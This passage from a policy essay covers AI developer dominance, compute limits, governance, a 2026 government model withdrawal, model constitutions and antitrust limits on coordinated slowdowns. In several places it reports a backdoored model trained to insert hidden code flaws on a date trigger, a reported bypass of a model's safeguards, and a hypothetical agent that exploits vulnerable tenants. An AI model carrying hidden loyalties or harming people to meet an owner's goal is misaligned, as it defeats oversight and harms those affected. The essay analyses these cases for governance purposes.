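A shortage of compute is the most serious obstacle to the loop. Automated researchers can suggest thousands of experiments, but running them takes chips. If labour contributes only half of research output and compute is fixed, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1/2 − 1/*r*, so a lead widens only if *r* is above 2. Without the compute limit, *r* would only have to be above 1.

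Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of compute and that training a new model takes months, but think developers could work around both limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This is a good argument for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but a weaker one for problems that appear only in the largest training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. If compute turns out to be the limit, the developer with the most compute would have the advantage, and Anthropic rents compute from companies that own rival developers.

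Rivals can automate their research too. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace a year earlier, a clear gap should have opened by then, unless it withheld its best models from release. Equal automation gives the follower the same tools as the leader, and a follower with more compute can catch up. The race still may not stay close, because a constant lag in months can become a growing difference in capability.

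Rivals could also steal the leader's research, though theft is more likely to shorten a lead than to end it. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for it, and perhaps the weights. Automation might make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them. A thief would also need enough chips to use what it stole, and would fall behind again if the leader's research kept accelerating.

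Finally, much of the economy is physical. A model may design a drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials and building a chip factory take years. A developer whose AI works only through computers could still earn a great deal, since office work accounts for a large share of wages, and the AI could design robots to do physical work. But a developer with a six-month lead would probably lose it before its first factory opened.

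### How to tell whether a lead is widening

Comparisons of public models can't answer the question, because they miss whatever developers keep internally. Better measurements would compare several developers at the same time:

| Measurement | Sign of a widening lead | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of each developer's best internal model on the same private tests | The difference grows every quarter | None published; released models were almost level in October |
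| Time to double software efficiency with the same compute | It shortens, and fastest at the leader | METR's estimate of overall progress at one developer |
| Software doublings for each doubling of research effort (*r*) | Above 1, or above 2 if compute limits half of research | Estimates from past research by people |
| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | It lengthens at the leader while rivals fall further behind | No systematic data |

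Measuring how much AI helps programmers is becoming harder. METR (2026) found in February that its experiment on programmers' productivity no longer gave reliable results, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least, so the experiment understated AI's effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the models' own research abilities are also getting harder to measure. To compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, an outside group would need all three to grant it the access METR had at Anthropic and to let it publish the results.

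## When wealth becomes control, and whose aims the models serve

The fourth premise, that nobody can overrule a dominant supplier, is false for now in the United States, because in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models within hours. The premise could become true if the government and most businesses came to depend on a model they could not replace. The public also gains little from a government's power over developers if the officials who use it are not accountable to anyone.

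### Income, companies and conduct

Control over income means deciding who receives a developer's profit. Control over the company means choosing its directors and, through them, what it builds and sells. Control over the models' conduct means deciding what they will do, for whom, and what they will refuse. Standard Oil's owners had the first two kinds of control but nothing like the third, because they couldn't make kerosene work only for certain people or purposes.

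Suppose a developer earns $650 billion a year, the threshold set earlier for unprecedented income, and gives 99% of it to American adults, about $2,400 each. The founder lives on a modest salary but alone decides whose instructions the models follow. By then the models run payrolls, draft court filings and maintain the software of most banks. The founder could have them give weak advice to lawyers suing the company, or stop working for a state whose legislature passed a law the founder dislikes. The people who receive the $2,400 could not prevent this, and some would hesitate to complain if the founder could also stop the payments.

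Now suppose the founder keeps all the profit, but an elected legislature decides what the models may refuse and whom they must serve. The founder is far richer but has less power over everyone else. The founder could still spend the money on lobbying and election campaigns, but rivals and voters can resist those more easily than they can resist a model that runs their bank.

### Votes, courts and armies

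In his January essay, Amodei argues that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population. People who produce most of what a country consumes and pay most of its taxes can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, so governments have a reason to listen to them between elections. If AI did the work, this leverage would disappear, and a small group with enormous wealth could control policy. Amodei worries that this is already starting. He notes that data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties technology companies' interests to the government's, and that these companies are reluctant to criticise the government.

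Losing economic leverage would not in itself take away anyone's vote. Retired people can't strike, yet they are among the most powerful groups in American politics. About three-quarters of citizens over 65 voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those under 25, and politicians rarely dare to cut pensions. But retired people also have allies in younger workers, who expect to receive the same pensions one day, whereas a population in which hardly anyone worked would have to rely on votes alone.

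Votes and court rulings have an effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on them. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Amodei argues that autocracies have been limited in how much they can repress by their need for people willing to carry it out. He fears that one person or a small group could command an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation.

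Mass unemployment would therefore leave democratic institutions in place but easier to overthrow. The greater danger is that AI also replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order. Replacing them would require a government to adopt the technology as well as a company to supply it, and voters could forbid this while they still have leverage.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments already hardly need their people's work because oil can pay for the state, so rulers gain little by educating their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. Unlike oil, AI would not run out, and it would also replace the people an oil state still needs, such as soldiers and engineers.

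They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If taxes on AI companies came to supply nearly as large a share while income taxes shrank, governments would depend much less on their citizens' earnings.

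Oil income has led to very different results. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the comparable figure fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and suppress it with drones.

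Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for it to do so. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship changed after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

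Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international oil companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or negotiated better contracts, and autocrats could then use the income to keep taxes low and reward supporters. If this is right, moving AI profits from companies to an unaccountable government could harm democracy more than leaving them with the companies. But the oil companies were foreign and took much of their profit abroad. A domestic AI developer could spend its profit on politics at home, so the oil companies' record is weak evidence of how much harm such a developer might do.

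The evidence is also much stronger for autocracies than for democracies. Ross (2015) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that since 1960 no autocracy with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. For existing democracies, some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no such benefit, and a few find that the effect depends on the strength of their institutions. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and colleagues studied 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015 and found that limits on executive power could prevent resource income from weakening the tax system.

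This supports Drago and Laine's view that democracy has to come before the income, but not the idea that a country like the United States would stop being democratic because its revenue came from AI. But no oil state has ever been able to do without nearly all its workers, so the comparison may be too reassuring.

*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, an open letter from DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, proposes making AI available to everyone. Access would help people who can use AI to earn a living or start a business. But it would restore little bargaining power if the advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies, as Amodei argues about open-weight models.

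### Who can overrule a developer from inside

At most of the leading American developers, outside shareholders can't overrule the people in charge. The table shows who has the final say under each company's formal rules.

| Developer | Who has the final say | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general shareholder matters; a trust elects most directors | Popular AI |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors | Company announcement, 2025 |
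| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half of the parent company's votes | Company filings |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes at its owner, SpaceX | Company filings |

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the design to that of the New York Times, where a family's shares elect most of the directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Amodei and his six co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes, would win even if every other shareholder opposed them. If the seven decided how to vote by simple majority among themselves, four of them could determine the outcome.

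*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this could protect long-term research and costly safety rules from investors who want faster profits, but that it protects the founders' mistakes equally well. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which will gain control once enough founders leave, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

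Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said was happening "almost by accident". Fortune (2026) reports that he also saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses like fraud, is probably not enough for AI companies.

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of compute, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could have left it in charge of a company with few employees.

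Suppliers can also apply pressure. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to lend it money for the payments, and in November 2026 it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That is less than 0.1% of the company, so Broadcom's influence comes from the equipment and the loans. Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure in its filing (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Suppliers that expect that much money have little reason to cut Anthropic off, unless they also own a rival.

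Employees can stop a project that needs them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. An open letter from 700 engineers saved Altman's job at OpenAI, but it would not have done so if the company had needed only 50 of them. If AI takes over more of a developer's research, staff will lose leverage, as citizens might, because they will be needed less.

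### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

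The two sides disagree about the reason for the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The partner was Amazon, so a supplier's report led to the order, whether or not Amazon wanted that.

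The government lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 went only to American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request.

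The legal basis for the order was weak. Rozenshtein considers it plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concludes that "no single regime squarely supports the directive". Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. Anthropic complied on the day it received the letter, so its models went off sale despite these doubts.

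This is strong evidence that the American government can stop a developer from selling a model, but weaker evidence that it could do so with a dominant model, because customers had used these two for only a few days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If hospitals and tax offices ran on a model, switching it off would hurt the government's own voters. Officials might prefer to keep it running under their own orders, which would come close to nationalisation.

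The order also moved some power to a small part of the government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump took control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. That control could serve purposes other than safety. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street, a free-market think tank, says the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company.

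Anthropic kept its contract terms in that dispute and lost the customer. So the government has gained a veto over releases and some say over who may use the strongest models, but not the profit or the power to write the models' rules. It can still use the veto to bargain for more, because a company that needs approval for its next model has a reason to give way on surveillance. In his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, Amodei ranks the governments of democracies that lead in AI above AI companies. He runs one of those companies, but the events of February and June give his ranking some support.

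Anthropic had asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through clear and fair procedures. Such a law would reduce the risk of arbitrary orders, because a court could check each order against the rules. But it would protect only people who can vote for the lawmakers, and foreign users of Fable 5 lost access by order of a government they had no part in choosing.

### Faithful to whom

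Developers often call a model aligned if it reliably does what its developer or user intends. Alignment with broad interests is a stricter standard that also requires the model to serve people in general. Suppose a landlord with 50,000 flats tells an agent to raise as much income as the law allows. The agent works out which tenants are too old or ill to move and raises their rents the most. It harms the tenants by doing what its owner asked. Better methods for making models obedient would make the agent more effective at following such instructions, but wouldn't improve the instructions themselves.

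In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked xAI's Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, the model searched for posts on the subject by its owner, Elon Musk. xAI said this was unintended and changed the model's instructions. Similar behaviour would be harder to notice if a developer trained it into a model that did not show its searches.

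People disagree about what their broad interests are, so someone has to decide. A model that obeys every lawful order serves whoever gives the orders. Training it to refuse harmful orders gives more influence to the people who train its judgement of harm. The companies' published rules combine the two approaches.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the people involved act openly. The constitution absolutely forbids only a few things, and one of them is helping anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of military, political or economic control.

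The word "illegitimate" leaves out much of what this dispute is about. A developer that lawfully won most of the economy's business by selling a better product would probably break none of these rules. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist if Anthropic decides to retrain it or shut it down. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can verify a model's values, but it means Claude can keep refusing only as long as Anthropic allows it.

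OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Human agency bears most directly on concentrated power. A 2025 version had already committed OpenAI not to let its models be used to undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. The Model Spec relies more on human instructions and less on the model's own judgement than Anthropic's text does, so it matters even more who sets the boundaries.

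### Making the promises checkable

Each company can change its text without anyone else's consent. Google dropped its promise about weapons in less than seven years. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. A tenant whose rent rose because of a model could not sue to enforce it without such a stake.

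A developer could make its promises harder to abandon by writing them into its charter and requiring an independent trust's consent to change them. It could also announce changes months in advance and publish every earlier version. Outsiders would still have to check that the model follows the published text, and they can't fully establish this by testing its public behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A developer could hide loyalty to one person in the same way, and testers who didn't know the trigger would probably miss it.

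Inspectors would therefore need records of the training data and of who approved each change, access to the models that a developer uses only internally, and proof that the version in use is the one they inspected. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of compute in unaccountable ways. That is easier to check than a promise about a model's values, because a data centre can log who started each job, and an auditor can compare the log with the electricity bill. But an auditor whom the developer pays and can dismiss would be a weak check, and one who reports only to the president would add to the problem of June 2026.

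Every proposal for dealing with a dominant developer raises the questions of who would receive the income and who would decide what its models are for. The developer that gives away 99% of its profit changes who receives the income but still decides what its models are for. The June order only partly changed who makes that decision, and it didn't change who receives the income.

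## Antitrust and utility regulation

American antitrust law forbids certain ways of winning or keeping a monopoly, not monopoly itself, so it would not stop a developer that came to dominate the economy simply by having the best model. Even the quickest of the famous cases took three and a half years from lawsuit to settlement. Merger review and utility-style rules can work earlier, though strict rules could slow innovation. Antitrust law can also conflict with safety, because competitors that agree to slow development together may be breaking it.

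### What competition law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. In a 1966 case against the alarm company Grinnell, the Supreme Court explained that a violation requires both monopoly power and wilful conduct to gain or keep it. Growth through a better product, business skill or luck is lawful. Courts usually look for a lasting market share of about two-thirds or more, and then for conduct that keeps rivals out by means other than serving customers better.

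In the United States, a developer that wins 90% of the market because its model is better can legally triple its price. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that the chance to charge monopoly prices is part of what leads companies to take risks. The developer would break the law if it paid cloud companies not to sell rival models or made large customers promise not to use them.

Refusing to sell a model to other businesses is the most extreme route to dominance and one of the hardest to challenge. A developer trying to become the "only private company" would have to do this, and it probably could legally, because American companies can generally choose their customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a large ski resort ended a profitable joint ticket to hurt a smaller neighbour. A developer that cut off a coding tool it had supplied for years might fall under this exception,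 but it could answer that it needed the chips for its own research.

European Union law also permits dominance but forbids its abuse. It is stricter because courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and because an unfairly high price can itself be an abuse, although such cases are rare.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, because regulators don't have to prove abuse. It applies to "gatekeepers", mainly companies that have at least €7.5 billion in annual European revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion, and that run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals', for example, and must let users remove most preinstalled apps. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. The Act lists search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models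 as such. A popular chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant, but a model sold only to other businesses is harder to place in any of the listed categories.

### Four cases and how long they took

The approximate dates of dominance below mark when Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, when Congress let AT&T buy competitors with regulators' approval, and when Google handled about 80% of American searches.

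| Company | Dominance | Lawsuit | Remedy | Years from dominance to remedy | Years from lawsuit to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1880 | 1906 | 1911 | 31 | 4.5 |
| AT&T | 1921 | 1974 | 1984 | 63 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1990 | 1998 | 2001 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Google (search) | 2009 | 2020 | 2025 | 16 | 5 |

By the time the Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, its share of refining had already fallen to about 65%, largely because new companies such as Texaco and Gulf had grown on Texan oil. Prices did not clearly fall after the breakup. The same shareholders owned all the successors, which at first mostly kept to their own regions. According to his biographer, Rockefeller's fortune tripled from about $300 million within two years, as cars increased demand for petrol and investors could see how profitable the separate companies were.

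The AT&T case did the most for competition. The company settled in 1982 and in 1984 gave up its local telephone companies, which then had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to about 50% by the mid-1990s. Long-distance prices fell by roughly 40% in six years, though partly because regulators moved some costs onto local bills. AT&T's shareholders received shares in the seven new regional companies, which did well.

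In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to separate Windows from its other software. A year later an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned the breakup. Microsoft then settled, agreeing to share technical information and let computer makers promote rival browsers. By then Netscape, the browser at the centre of the case, had lost the market to Microsoft's browser. Windows kept over 90% of its market for years and did not become noticeably cheaper, and Bill Gates remained the richest American for most of the next fifteen years. Some observers think the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, which is plausible but impossible to test.

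Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, mainly by paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let it keep paying for default placement. He held back partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The value of Google's parent company rose by more than $200 billion the day after the decision. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed in February. In a separate case, another judge found in April 2025 that Google had monopolised parts of online advertising technology, and the government asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange.

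None of these remedies made the owners noticeably poorer. A breakup changes who controls which business, but shareholders keep their shares, so antitrust law is a poor tool for redistributing a developer's profits. Antitrust cases are also slow compared with AI development. In the earlier example of a self-reinforcing research lead, growth became mathematically infinite after 41 months, about as long as the Microsoft case took to settle.

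### Tools that could work earlier

American regulators can challenge a merger even if it would not create a monopoly, because the law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under the merger guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Combining companies with shares of *a* and *b* per cent adds 2*ab* points, so a developer with 34% of the market would add 204 points by buying one with 3%.

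This test misses deals between companies in different layers of the industry. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face does not raise the index, because one sells chips and the other hosts models. Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra's research recommends particular scrutiny of such deals. Merger review also does not apply to a developer that grows without buying other companies, which is mostly how Anthropic and OpenAI grew.

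Cloud partnerships are harder to classify. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It concluded in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that such deals gave cloud companies consultation rights and required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Regulators could ban exclusive terms in these contracts without unwinding the investments.

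A non-discrimination duty would require a developer to sell to everyone on the same terms. Korinek and Vipra think such a duty will become necessary once AI resembles an essential service such as electricity, to stop a private monopoly from deciding arbitrarily who has access.

Such a duty is easy to evade when the developer competes with its customers. Suppose a developer charges a rival coding tool $60 a month per user for tokens that cost $30 to produce, and each company spends another $50 per user on software and support. The rival must charge at least $110 to break even, while the developer can sell its own tool for $100 and make $20. If the law requires the developer to charge its own tool division $60 too, the division shows a loss of $10, but the company as a whole still makes $20 and the rival can't match its price without losing money.

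A company that supplies its rivals can charge them so much, relative to its own retail prices, that they cannot compete profitably. European courts can treat this as an abuse called a margin squeeze. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it is not illegal if the company has no duty to sell to the rival.

Separating models from applications would remove a model developer's motive to favour its own applications, such as a coding tool. But deciding where to separate them is difficult. AT&T's local and long-distance networks met at a known physical point, but a product such as ChatGPT combines a model with search, memory and other tools. Separation would also make it harder for model developers to learn from how programmers correct a coding agent's work.

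Rate regulation, which state commissions apply to electricity, is the strictest option, but it would struggle to keep up with falling AI prices. In 2025 OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model, but by August it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model. A commission that took a year to approve the o3 price would have approved a price eight times what OpenAI was charging for the better model. Guaranteed returns on capital would also reward a developer for buying more chips than it needed.

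### Whether to act now or wait

Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, both law professors, want governments to act before one company has a monopoly. As Goldstein and Salib summarise their argument, waiting would leave existing harm unaddressed and give a future monopolist time to organise against regulation. The history of railway regulation supports the second point, since Standard Oil's allies in Congress blocked an early railway bill. Narechania and Sitaraman consider regulating prices and products, publicly financing competitors, and introducing new forms of corporate governance.

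Goldstein and Salib think price and quality regulation would be "a disaster for AI", even if AI were a natural monopoly. They argue that nobody can predict which research will work, so the best way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that set quality standards for one approved supplier would end this process. They cite the idea, from the 2025 Nobel Prize-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. A market with about four leaders and cheap followers a few months behind might be close to that point.

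According to one textbook, regulation often outlives the monopoly that justified it. American railways faced serious competition from lorries by the 1930s. Congress responded by regulating lorries too, and didn't deregulate either industry until around 1980.

This is a strong argument against setting prices while followers remain close. It is weaker if a lead can become permanent, because Goldstein and Salib's advice to do nothing "at least for now" assumes that governments can still act later. Suppose early rules would cost a fraction *e* of AI's benefits, a permanent monopoly would cost a fraction *m*, and *p* is the probability that acting early would prevent such a monopoly when acting later would not. Early rules are worth their cost if:

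*p* × *m* > *e*

If a monopoly would destroy 40% of the benefits and early rules would destroy 5%, early action makes sense when *p*, the probability of monopoly, is above 12.5%. Rate regulation would probably destroy far more than 5%, but merger review and a ban on exclusive contracts would reduce the benefits so little that they would be worthwhile even if *p* were only 1 or 2%. Goldstein and Salib mainly object to managed monopoly, and they accept that measures to increase competition fit their analysis.

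The argument also relies on followers copying the leader, which gets harder if the leader doesn't release its best model. A sensible compromise would be to use the less burdensome tools now, require developers to report the capabilities of their internal models, and consider stricter rules if the gap between developers widens for several quarters.

### When slowing down is illegal

More competition can make AI less safe. A developer only a month ahead of its rivals can't spend six months testing a model and still be first, as one with a two-year lead could. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes this as a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all slow down, but each keeps going because it believes it is more careful than the others. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.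 A monopoly would also be dangerous, because an error in one widely used model could affect most of the economy at once.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, could prevent AI developers from agreeing not to train or release new models. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. An agreement not to train or release new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

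Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good.

Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop developing similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

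| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Little, since rivals may continue |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still stops the others | Greater |
| All sign a formal agreement to pause | High, since a court may treat it as illegal per se | Greatest, if they can verify it |

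The features that make a pause work, such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties, would also prove an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves. A company's lawyers could therefore advise against an agreement that might have survived in court.

### The exemption dispute of autumn 2026

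In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments then seek a global agreement. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.

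It is not entirely clear what the companies wanted. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because a joint slowdown reduces output, unlike talks about how to test a model.

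Sam Altman backed Amodei's call and said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs see harm to paying subscribers. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. It contains no leaked documents and doesn't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. These public statements are fairly weak evidence that anyone agreed to a specific limit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable models within two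 months. But an agreement to restrict output can be illegal even if it fails.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, made the clearest objection, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His concern about the combination is well founded. If four leading companies slowed down alone, followers would catch up and the leaders would lose customers. Regulation that also held back the followers would remove that risk. If each leader then cut its research spending from $20 billion a year to $10 billion, the four would save a total of $40 billion a year, giving them a commercial reason to slow down even if their fears were sincere.

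Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition increases the risks, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That gives the company an interest in preserving the current order, but also more to lose from a genuine pause than a weaker rival.

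Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. Companies can already request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned agreement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so the survey was not representative, but the respondents came from across the political spectrum.

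In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. The Defense Production Act, for instance, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

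Informal government approval would not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow development together. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had fixed prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement that six companies signed in September. The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, so it would probably not protect a joint slowdown either. Legal protection is no easier to get in Europe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that companies there have nobody to ask for a waiver. They must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception, though the European Commission can offer informal guidance.

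Felstead explains that a law that set the pace would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that included risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Legislation is better than an exemption because legislators, not the four companies, would decide how fast to go. It would still need rules that smaller developers could afford to follow, or it would give the leaders the protection Ferguson worries about.

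### Customers and everyone else

These tools affect who receives AI's income much more than they affect what the models are for:

| Tool | Who receives the income | Who decides what the models are for |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup | The same owners, and customers if prices fall | Several companies instead of one |
| Non-discrimination duty | Some goes to businesses that compete with the developer | The developer, but it can't refuse customers arbitrarily |
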